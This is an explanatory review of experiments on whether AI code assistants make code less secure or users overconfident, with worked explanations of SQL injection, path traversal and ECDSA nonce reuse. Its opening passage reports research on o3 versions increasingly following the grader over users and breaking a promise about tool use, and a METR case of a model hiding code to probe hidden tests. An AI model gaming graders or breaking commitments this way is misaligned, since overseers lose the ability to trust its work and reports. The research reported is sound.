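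Training on tests may also change what a model does when users want one answer and the grader, the automatic process that scores answers during training, rewards another. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

They gave copies of each version further training on invented documents about coding style. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred double quotation marks in Python and that users preferred single ones. For another, the documents reversed these preferences. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in Python, so the researchers could measure the grader's influence by subtracting one rate from the other:

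$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants double, users want single})-R(\text{grader wants single, users want double})$$

Here $R$ is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference. The researchers first converted the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% would remain comparable. They also tested two other style choices, and repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of users.

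Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions of o3. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

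In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was the more honest of the two when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so good behaviour under one grader may not carry over to another.

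OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the researchers could not rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured the grader. They also did not measure whether the late versions wrote more faulty code. But a model that follows its grader has little reason to go beyond what the tests check. Højmark and colleagues also cite a newer case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

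## The Stanford experiment on code assistants and security

Ordinary tests check what a program does for honest users, so a program can pass them all and still let an attacker in. Perry and colleagues tested whether AI help makes such flaws more common by giving 33 programmers a code assistant and comparing their work with that of 14 programmers who had none. The assistant users wrote secure code less often on four of five tasks, yet rated their code as more secure on all five. The experiment used a 2022 model, and the statistical evidence for the difference in security is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

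### Five tasks and a model that continued text

The researchers recruited 54 people by email and word of mouth at two large US universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. A short question about a for-loop screened out people who couldn't program. Seven failed it or quit, which left 47. Two thirds of these were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals.

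| Task | Language | What a secure answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key | Python | A strong cipher, correct padding and a way to detect tampering |
| Sign a message with a given key | Python | A suitable method and a good source of random numbers |
| Open a file, but only inside the folder `/safedir` | Python | A check that catches every route out of the folder |
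| Add a student's name and age to a database | JavaScript | Protection against SQL injection |
| Turn a whole number into text with commas | C | No memory errors or overflows, and checks for failed operations |

A sixth task was to display a user's text in a browser window. The researchers dropped it because the wording was too vague, and many participants had used a pop-up box or a log message.

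Only the folder task mentioned a restriction on access. The researchers explained after the session that they would be looking for security mistakes. Participants in both groups had two hours and could do the tasks in any order, run their code and search the web.

The assistant used codex-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Unlike a chatbot, Codex continued whatever text it received. A participant could type the first line of a function and get the rest, or describe the task in a comment. About a fifth of participants gave it instructions such as "write a function", although that wording is rare in the public code that Codex had learned from. Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task and could copy the output into their own program.

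Two raters judged each final program for correctness and security. The researchers also used the screen recordings to trace where each mistake came from.

### Fewer secure answers on four tasks

This table gives the share of each group that wrote a fully secure answer, with the number of people that each percentage implies.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% (7 of 33) | 43% (6 of 14) |
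| Signing | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Restricted folder | 12% (4 of 33) | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Database | 36% (12 of 33) | 50% (7 of 14) |

The control group also did badly: no more than half of its members wrote secure code on any of these tasks. Not all the other answers were open to attack, though. The percentages include people who left the task blank or whose code did not run, and on some tasks the raters had a middle category, "partially secure".

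In an earlier version of the paper, which graded a few answers differently, 64% of people in each group wrote partially secure code on the signing task. A third of the assistant group submitted something that did not run or that the raters couldn't assess, compared with a seventh of the control group. This was the main reason the assistant group had fewer secure answers, so the signing result partly reflects unfinished work.

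In the encryption task, participant 1010, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, asked the assistant for code. The assistant wrote a function that used AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that also produces an authentication tag. The recipient needs this tag to check that nobody has altered the message. The function encrypted the text correctly but did not return the tag, and the participant assumed the tag was unnecessary.

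In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only how the file's path began:

```python
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
```

The path `/safedir/../private/grades.txt` passes this check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the program opens a file outside `/safedir`. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can have the same effect. A secure program works out where the path really leads, then checks that location. Participants who did this usually knew the technique already or had found it on the web. The low scores are striking because this was the only task with an instruction to keep something out.

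The C task was inconclusive. The assistant often replied in JavaScript or another language, and nobody copied its output directly. Participant 1045 added "function in c" and "with commas" to the prompt and eventually got code that produced commas. The code passed the participant's tests but reserved too little memory. In C, a piece of text ends with a zero byte, so the nine characters of "7,000,000" take up ten bytes. Writing the tenth byte into a nine-byte space overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Other participants avoided security mistakes by solving an easier problem, such as one without commas, or by writing code too broken to assess.

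In the earlier version of the paper, assistant users also wrote working code less often than the control group. A database function that added the student was written by 58% of assistant users and 71% of the control group. On the encryption task, 67% of assistant users and 79% of the control group wrote correct code. These gaps are small for groups of this size, but they give no sign that people gave up security to get more programs working.

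### How a student's name becomes a command

The obvious way to add a student to the `STUDENTS` table is to join pieces of text into a command in SQL, the language that the database accepts. In JavaScript, where `+` joins text, it might look like this:

```javascript
db.execute("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('"
           + name + "', " + age + ")");
```

If the name is Amina and the age is 20, the database receives a valid command:

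```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Amina', 20)
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But a user can type a quotation mark too. Suppose someone enters this as their name, adapted from a well-known joke that *About Bobby Tables and SQL injection* explains:

```text
Robert', 20); DROP TABLE STUDENTS;--
```

The function joins the pieces as before, and the database receives:

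```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Robert', 20); DROP TABLE STUDENTS;--', 20)
```

The quotation mark after "Robert" ends the name early. The rest of the input completes the first command and adds another, which deletes the whole table. The two dashes mark what follows as a comment, so the leftover characters cause no error. Some database libraries don't allow two commands at once, which would stop this attack. But an attacker could still change the first command, for instance to add extra students.

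The function has no way to mark which parts of the text the programmer wrote and which came from the user. A prepared statement solves this by sending them separately:

```javascript
db.execute("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)",
           [name, age]);
```

The database reads the command first, with question marks as placeholders, and settles what it will do. It then receives the two values and treats them only as data. If someone enters the malicious name, the database stores a student with a very strange name, and the table survives. (The exact function differs between database libraries.)

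Removing dangerous characters from the input is a weaker defence, because the programmer has to anticipate every trick. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists prepared statements first among its defences. It strongly discourages relying on escaping, which means marking special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text.

A tester who enters only "Amina" can't tell the two functions apart, since both add her to the table. A student named O'Brien would accidentally expose the problem, because in the unsafe function the apostrophe ends the name after the O and causes an error. But a programmer who sees that error may think the problem is only with apostrophes and fix only that.

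Perry and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes wrote prepared statements, which protect against SQL injection, but more often built queries by joining strings, which can leave code vulnerable. Participant 1042, who had two years of programming experience, asked it for a function that would add the inputs to a table called "Students" and copied the unsafe code it returned. In the earlier version of the paper, 12 assistant users wrote code open to SQL injection, and the researchers traced the flaw to the assistant in 10 of those cases. They counted a mistake as the assistant's even if the participant or a website had also contributed.

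This tracing shows how the flaw got into the code, but some of the ten might have made the same mistake without an assistant. People were writing such code long before AI assistants. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered prepared statements since 2004, yet CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) describes the flaw as persistent in commercial software. The alert followed attacks on thousands of organisations through a single file-transfer product. A model trained on public code will learn from many examples of the unsafe pattern.

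### A signature that passes its test

The signing task provides the clearest example of a sensible check that missed a flaw. Participant 1008, who had programmed for 44 years but had never taken a security class, asked the assistant for a function that signs a message. The code failed at first because it didn't import a library it needed. The participant identified the library, `ecdsa`, from the error messages, added the import, wrote some tests and submitted the answer when they passed. The raters judged it correct but insecure.

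A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a private key and that nobody has changed it since. The natural test is to sign a message and verify the result, as in this example from python-ecdsa's *Pure-Python ECDSA and ECDH*, the library's documentation:

```python
signature = sk.sign(b"message")
assert vk.verify(signature, b"message")
```

The same documentation warns that the library "was not designed with security in mind" and recommends another library for data that needs protection. An attacker who can measure how long the computer takes to sign a message may be able to work out the private key. No test of this kind would reveal that weakness, because the signature itself is valid.

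Perry and colleagues reported that the most common mistake among assistant users on this task was unsafe randomness, which came from the choice of library. The method, ECDSA, needs a fresh random number for every signature. Leaving out some details, it calculates

$$s=\frac{z+rd}{k}$$

where $z$ is a number computed from the message, $d$ is the private key, $k$ is the random number and $r$ is a number computed from $k$. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. (The arithmetic works on remainders after division by a fixed prime number, but the algebra is the same.) If a program uses the same $k$ for two different messages, then $r$ is also the same, and anyone who has both messages and signatures can calculate

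$$k=\frac{z_1-z_2}{s_1-s_2}\qquad\text{and then}\qquad d=\frac{s_1k-z_1}{r}$$

The attacker then has the private key and can sign anything. Yet both of the original signatures would pass the test above.

The risk from participant 1008's code would have depended on where it ran. By default, `ecdsa` takes its random numbers from the operating system, which is normally a good source. The raters called an answer "partially secure" if randomness was its only fault. The library also has a safer function, `sign_deterministic`, which calculates $k$ from the private key and the message and so needs no random source. Participants who answered securely used deterministic signatures or chose a library that the assistant was unlikely to suggest.

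### Who trusted the assistant, and who changed its code

For each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Perry and colleagues found that assistant users considered their answers more secure than the control group did on every task. The earlier version of the paper has separate averages for people whose answers were insecure:

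| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 3.43 | 3.11 |
| Restricted folder | 3.94 | 3.33 |
| Database | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.75 | 2.80 |

Since 3 is neutral, assistant users who wrote insecure database code leaned towards thinking it was insecure. They were overconfident only in comparison with the control group. The control group's figure for that task is one person's rating, because only one control participant wrote code open to injection.

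The encryption ratings are more worrying because assistant users with insecure code were slightly more confident than those with secure code (3.50 versus 3.11), so their ratings were not a useful warning. In the control group, people with secure code rated it 3.43 and people with insecure code rated theirs 2.00, so they seem to have had some idea of whether their code was secure.

Assistant users also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure answers gave an average rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because only four assistant users solved the task securely. On every task, average trust was higher among those with insecure answers, though on some the difference was small.

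Trust may have led people to accept flawed code. One participant said during the session, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another, who was very weak at JavaScript, trusted the machine to know more. But knowledge alone could also explain the pattern. Someone who already knows how to check a path will probably write secure code and also notice that the assistant's check is inadequate. Participants rated their trust after doing the work, so some may have given a low rating because they had caught the assistant making a mistake.

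How participants used the output is somewhat better evidence than what they reported. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their programs, while those with security experience copied 7%. The gap was similar on the encryption task (22% versus 9%), but there was almost no gap on the signing and folder tasks.

The researchers measured editing by comparing each final answer with the most similar output the assistant had given that participant. They used edit distance, the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and adjusted it for length. 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from near-copies to almost entirely different code.

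Perry and colleagues conclude that secure answers may require informed changes by the user. That fits the examples, but edit distance can't distinguish someone who improved the assistant's code from someone who ignored it and wrote their own, or took code from a website. It is also a poor guide to whether a change was useful. Renaming every variable produces a large edit distance without fixing anything, while replacing joined text with question marks, or `sign` with `sign_deterministic`, changes only a few characters and can remove a serious flaw.

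Many participants fed the assistant's previous output back to it as the next prompt, which sometimes kept them on a flawed approach. Participant 1036, for example, reused the assistant's code several times and trusted its suggestion of the `ecdsa` library. Reusing output this way was much less common in prompts that led to secure answers. Only 1% of all prompts mentioned security or safety.

Participants could also change the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who didn't. More varied output may have included better suggestions. But participants chose whether to change the setting, and about half never did. The researchers acknowledge that people comfortable with programming tools may both experiment more and write safer code.

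### How much can 14 people show?

In simple comparisons between the groups, Perry and colleagues found statistically significant differences on several tasks. These results are fragile because each control participant makes up 7% of that group. On the signing task, one of 33 assistant users and three of 14 control participants wrote secure solutions. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one of those three control participants had written an insecure solution, the p-value would be about 0.15. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives 0.07 for the actual numbers.

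The result also depends on which answers are compared. Database answers were secure 36% of the time with the assistant and 50% without it, a difference that is far from significant by the same test (p = 0.38). But in the earlier version of the paper, 36% of answers with the assistant and 7% without it were open to injection, which was reported as a significant difference (p = 0.041). That version also listed 39% and 64% of answers as secure. The control group's drop from 64% to 50% in the published paper amounts to two people.

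The control group also appears to have had more programming experience. About three in ten people in each group had taken a security class, but judging by the paper's list of participants, the typical control participant had been programming for six years and the typical assistant user for four. This could have made the assistant look worse than it was.

The researchers' regressions adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming. They corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. With five tests, for any result to be significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, or the next below 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The regressions in the earlier version of the paper show how demanding this correction is. An odds ratio below 1 means that assistant users were less likely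 to write secure code.

| Task | Odds ratio for a secure answer | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.20 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| Database | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.02 |
| Signing | 0.13 | 0.159 | 0.03 |
| Restricted folder | 0.42 | 0.386 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.848 | 0.05 |

None of the p-values meets its threshold, and no effect of the assistant passed the correction in the published regressions either. Some of the estimated effects are very large but also very uncertain. For encryption, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.04 to 0.97. On the same task, not having taken a security class was associated with an odds ratio of 0.21, so it seemed to matter about as much as having the assistant.

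The regressions also required the researchers to classify each answer as secure or insecure. They counted partially secure answers as secure in the encryption and folder tasks but as insecure in the signing and C tasks, reasoning that a partial failure is more serious in some tasks than in others. This is fair, though another sensible grouping could have given different results.

With so few participants, combining the tasks is more informative than analyzing each one separately. The combined odds ratio was about 0.53, with a p-value of 0.056. If half of the answers written without the assistant were secure, this ratio would imply that about 35% were secure with it. Working back from the p-value gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 1.02, which under the same assumption means between 22% and 50% secure answers with the assistant. The data are therefore compatible with the assistant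 seriously harming security and, just barely, with it doing no harm.

This assistant probably made code less secure on tasks like these, but the experiment could not measure well by how much. The estimates mostly point towards harm, and the recordings show insecure code passing from the assistant into people's answers, so it would be wrong to conclude from 0.056 that the assistant had no effect. Still, the abstract's statement that assistant users "wrote significantly less secure code" is too strong for what the regressions found.

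Perry and colleagues caution that university students may not represent working developers, who may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. No participant's job depended on the answers, and the researchers chose tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. Codex performed poorly on some of these tasks, especially in C. A later experiment with 159 freelance developers, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), found no significant difference in security between code written with Google's Gemini and code written without AI.

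## Whether later experiments found the same effect on security and confidence

Four other experiments have compared programmers working with and without an AI assistant. None found that AI made code significantly less secure, and the only one that tested for an effect on confidence reported no significant effect. In the three that measured confidence, many programmers were confident in flawed code whether or not they had used AI.

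### A shopping list in C

The first of these experiments appeared a few months before the Stanford one. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave computer science students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. The program stored its items in a linked list, a chain in which each record holds the memory address of the next. A careless programmer can easily make such a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Half the students received suggestions from code-cushman-001, a fast version of Codex. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 wrote code the researchers could analyse, 29 in each group.

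Three of the researchers read all the programs together, without knowing which group had written them, and counted severe security bugs per line of code. On average, students with the assistant had fewer of these bugs, and 22% fewer in functions that passed the basic tests. The difference was too uncertain to show that the assistant helped. The researchers instead tested whether it raised the rate of severe bugs by more than 10%, the limit they considered tolerable.

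This is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the groups are equal, so a failure to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by more than the chosen margin, and the data have to overturn it:

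$$H_0:\ \mu_{\text{assisted}} > 1.10\,\mu_{\text{control}} \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \mu_{\text{assisted}} < 1.10\,\mu_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of severe bugs per line. Sandoval and colleagues could reject the assumption for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). The second result matters more in practice, because programmers are more likely to release code that works. The 10% is the margin they chose, not an increase they measured.

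The result also depends on how one counts bugs. Students with the assistant wrote longer programs (281 lines on average, compared with 248), and counting bugs per line favours longer code. In functions that passed the tests, they had 2.24 severe bugs per function, compared with 2.14 for the control group. Some of that reversal may have occurred because the assisted students completed more of the error-prone functions.

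The researchers traced 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's programs to code the students had typed themselves, which made up 60% of the lines. So the assistant's code was about as buggy as theirs, but its suggestions could still spread a mistake. Twenty-four of these students stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which is dangerous if the program later releases that memory. For 17 of them, the mistake first appeared in a suggestion.

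### An easier task and a harder one

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each wrote two programs in C, one with Copilot and one without, with an hour for each. The easier program signed a user in, and the harder one carried out transactions listed in a file and then renamed the file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code.

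They scored each working program by the share of possible flaws it avoided. On the easier task, the median score was 82 out of 100 with or without Copilot. On the harder task, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, a difference of one and a half flaws out of twelve. The paper's abstract says that Copilot "accompanies a more secure solution when tackling harder problems", but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36). The published averages imply that only ten people with Copilot and eight without it had a working solution to the harder task.

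Asare and colleagues suggest that programmers facing a hard problem stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only two tasks and could not test it.

### What could explain the difference from Stanford

The programming language may explain part of the disagreement. Both of these experiments used C, and Perry and colleagues also found almost no difference between the groups on the one C task in their Stanford experiment. But their participants got little use out of the assistant on that task, so the similar result may be only weak evidence that the language matters.

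The kind of task probably matters more. In the encryption, signing and database tasks at Stanford, one bad suggestion from the assistant, such as using the wrong library or joining pieces of text into a command, could make the whole answer insecure. The security of a linked list depends on dozens of small checks, and students in both groups missed many of them.

The Stanford participants could ask Codex for a whole function, but the assistant in the shopping-list experiment offered at most 64 tokens at a time, so its users wrote most of the code themselves. Those users also had two weeks, while the Stanford participants had two hours for all their tasks. The Stanford researchers did not explain their interest in security until the session was over, whereas Asare and colleagues mentioned theirs at the start.

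Even the definition of security changed between experiments. Someone who removes nine of ten flaws does much better if the experiment counts bugs, but still fails if it accepts only fully secure answers. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* describes the results on AI-assisted coding as fragmented and dependent on study design, and recommends giving people and AI systems identical instructions and testing conditions. The early experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. Chance could also explain much of the variation in their results, because the groups had 8 to 33 people.

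### Freelancers with free and paid Gemini

In the largest experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues had 159 freelance developers from the hiring website Upwork finish a small web application in Python. The application had to let users register, log in, and add or delete links to other websites. A third of the developers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All the developers had two days and were asked to pay attention to security.

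The researchers scored the 138 programs that worked. Each program earned one point for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four other flaws. The average was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077). In the regression, paid Gemini appeared better than no AI (p = 0.025), but that difference was not significant after a correction for comparing several pairs of groups (p = 0.065).

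The average hides large differences between flaws. This table shows how many of the working programs had each one.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a user's text can run as code in someone else's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
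| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Password storage improved most with Gemini. A website should store each password as a salted hash, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse and that differs even between two users with the same password. Nineteen of 47 developers without AI failed to do this, compared with 17 of 91 with Gemini. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, or 0.03 after correcting for looking at five flaws. Gemini probably helped, although one participant reported that the code in its first answers stored passwords as plain text.

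The results for request forgery hardly changed. In this attack, an attacker puts a hidden form on a page they control. When someone who is logged in to the site opens that page, the form submits itself to the site's address for deleting a link. If the browser attaches the user's login cookie, the request looks genuine and the site deletes the link. The usual defence is to put a secret random token in each of the site's own forms and reject requests that lack it. A site without tokens works correctly in normal use, so a developer who tests the delete button will see nothing wrong. Only four participants mentioned guarding against this attack.

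More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but the paper gives two different figures for the size of the effect. For one standard deviation of extra experience, or about five years, the odds ratio is 1.43 in the text and 1.23 in the table of regression results. Both are statistically significant. If a developer with average experience passed 30% of the security checks, one with five more years would pass about 38% by the first figure and 35% by the second. Self-reported security experience did not help. People who reported some scored 1.95 on average and the others scored 2.20, and most of that gap came from the group with paid Gemini.

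Jost and colleagues also asked participants to rate the security of their own code from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These ratings are high for programs that earned fewer than half of the available points. But they differ little between the groups, and the paper reports no test of that difference.

### Professionals with Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. Both tasks involved security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and login. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission and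 without their password. The researchers told participants that they would judge the code on both function and security.

On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Developers with Copilot took 23 minutes on average, and those without it took 62. Everyone completed the connection task, but Copilot users did it in about half the time.

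None of the programs that the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, every developer failed to check the domain name on the server's certificate. A server proves its identity with a certificate that names its domain and is signed by a trusted organisation. A program has to verify both the name and the signature. Without the name check, an attacker can intercept the connection and present a valid certificate for another domain. A normal test doesn't reveal the omission, because the program connects to the genuine server either way. Most developers also allowed outdated versions of the security protocol, 18 of 22 with Copilot and 19 of 22 without.

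After each task, participants said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely.

| Task | Agreed, with Copilot | Agreed, without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Gmail access | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Both | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |

The totals are identical. The reversal on the Gmail task may have occurred because half of the developers without Copilot had no working program, which would make them less sure of it. Fewer people disagreed with the statement after using Copilot (3 of 44, compared with 8 of 44 without it), and more gave a neutral answer. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

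The security standard was strict, since a program counted as insecure if even one safeguard was missing. But the missing name check would let an attacker read or alter the traffic, so the developers who called their programs secure were wrong by a reasonable standard too, though some may have meant "secure enough for a short exercise".

### Nobody asks about security first

The same researchers read what participants had typed to Copilot. Seven of the 44 mentioned security, but five of those had copied the wording from the task description, and only the other two raised it deliberately. One of the two asked Copilot to double-check the security of its code, and Copilot corrected a setting that would have made the program accept any certificate.

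The researchers then tried this on the other developers' saved chats, adding a request to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated protocol versions and 42% of the missing name checks. It did much less on the Gmail task, where it warned about storing secrets in plain files but never mentioned several missing protections in the login process. A general request for security can therefore fix some flaws and miss others, and the developer may feel reassured anyway.

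Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 software engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers had just discussed security in an interview, yet the paper says none of them mentioned it in their first prompt, though a later passage says 12 of the 14 left it out. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was building a profile-update page and saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the submitted data, so anyone could have edited another person's profile by sending that person's ID.

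The other engineer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned a kind of attack the engineer had not considered. The two engineers had different levels of experience and had started using AI at different stages of their careers.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Their interviews support the claim that engineers see their work this way, but the researchers did not watch anyone code without AI. The tasks also stated no security requirements, and many programmers get a feature working first whatever tools they use. The sessions show that engineers may not mention a risk to the AI even when they know about it. The AI's default choices then stay in place unless someone reviews them.

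### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | AI system | People | Tasks | Security with AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex (davinci-002) | 47, mostly students | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Lower on four tasks, not significant after correction | Higher on all five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex (cushman-001) | 58 students | Linked list in C | Similar | None reported |
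| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25, mostly students | Two programs in C | No significant difference | Higher on the harder task, no test reported |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | 159 freelancers | Web application in Python | Slightly higher, not significant | Slightly higher, no test reported |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4o) | 44 professionals | Two security tasks in Java | No significant difference | No significant difference |

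### Does AI cause the overconfidence?

The claim that developers overrate the security of their code is easily confused with the claim that AI causes or increases this overconfidence.

The first claim is well supported. In the Copilot experiment with professionals, about 70% of the ratings expressed confidence in code that was never fully secure. The freelancers rated their code well above the middle of the scale, even though more than nine in ten of their programs were vulnerable to request forgery. Both findings also hold for people who had no AI, so someone who saw only the results for AI users might wrongly blame the tool for the overconfidence.

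An experiment supports the second claim only if confidence rises more than security when people use AI. Of the five experiments, only the Stanford one found this. On the harder task in the experiment by Asare and colleagues, people without Copilot were less confident, but their code also tended to be less secure, so their lower confidence was at least partly justified. Among the freelancers, ratings and security scores both rose slightly with Gemini. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but nothing suggests that the gap between belief and reality grew.

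The difference could come from who took part. Freelancers earn a living by promising good work, and if they are already confident, AI can't make them much more so. The Stanford control group was mostly students, and those who wrote insecure code often rated it poorly. The instructions could also explain the difference, because the later experiments told participants to attend to security. People who have tried to write secure code may feel they succeeded, with or without help, whereas the Stanford participants had to judge something they might not have thought about. None of the experiments varied these conditions, so both explanations are guesses.

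The tools have also changed. Unlike the Codex of 2022, Gemini and Copilot explain their suggestions and sometimes warn about risks, which could raise or lower a user's confidence. In the Gemini experiment, 12 participants said its explanations gave them reason to trust it, while 26 said suggestions that didn't work made them distrust it.

This evidence suggests that developers using AI are often overconfident about security, but it doesn't establish that AI is generally the cause.

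### What the null results can't rule out

The identical totals in the experiment with professionals don't rule out an effect of Copilot on confidence. With 44 ratings in each condition, a simple calculation puts the margin of error for the difference at about 19 percentage points either way. So Copilot could raise the share of confident developers from 70% to well over 80% among developers generally, and this sample might not have shown it.

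A floor effect also limits the security results from the same experiment. Nobody working without Copilot wrote a fully secure program, so Copilot could not have made such programs any rarer. Counting individual flaws only partly solves this problem, because nearly everyone made most of the same mistakes.

The Gemini experiment is more informative. The odds ratio for passing a security check with free Gemini, compared with no AI, was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.93). Developers without AI passed 36% of the checks, so the interval corresponds to a pass rate between 33% and 52% with free Gemini. This range is consistent with a substantial improvement in security but not with a large loss.

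The Stanford experiment's combined odds ratio ranged from roughly 0.28 to 1.02, which barely overlaps with this one. The two experiments scored security differently, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the harm seen with Codex, if real, did not carry over to a later tool on an ordinary web application.

Some of the Gemini result could still be due to which developers remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded 30 people who had broken the rules about which AI to use, then left out programs that didn't work, which removed 12 of 53 developers with free Gemini, 6 without AI and 3 with paid Gemini. If the 12 were weaker programmers, free Gemini looks safer than it was. The same problem affects the Gmail task, where the developers who completed it without Copilot may have been the stronger ones. Scoring only working code is sensible, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities,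 but it makes the groups less comparable than they were at the start.

### Newer models, without the developer

The newest AI systems in these experiments were GPT-4o, Gemini and, in the sessions without a control group, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers have tested the security of code from later models, but mostly with nobody supervising the models.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks based on 150 vulnerabilities, most of them from real public software. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack against it. Depending on the model, 74% to 91% of the programs worked, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25% of tasks. The researchers chose difficult cases in which the original software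 had been vulnerable, so the results don't show how often everyday code fails or whether people would have done better.

Asking for security also helps with coding agents. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex CLI (running on GPT-5.5) build 100 web applications each, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. With the paragraph, automatic scanners reported 35% fewer problems, and serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the findings.

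The paragraph also led the agents to roughly double the number of outside software packages that the applications relied on, and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some agents added login features to applications that had no users. The number of warnings per package did not rise overall, but the warnings depended heavily on which packages the agents chose. All the warnings that came only from newly added packages traced back to three of them, including one for hashing passwords. Twelve applications used alternatives that did the same jobs, and these had no serious warnings. Andročec therefore suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt, though twelve applications are a small basis for that advice.

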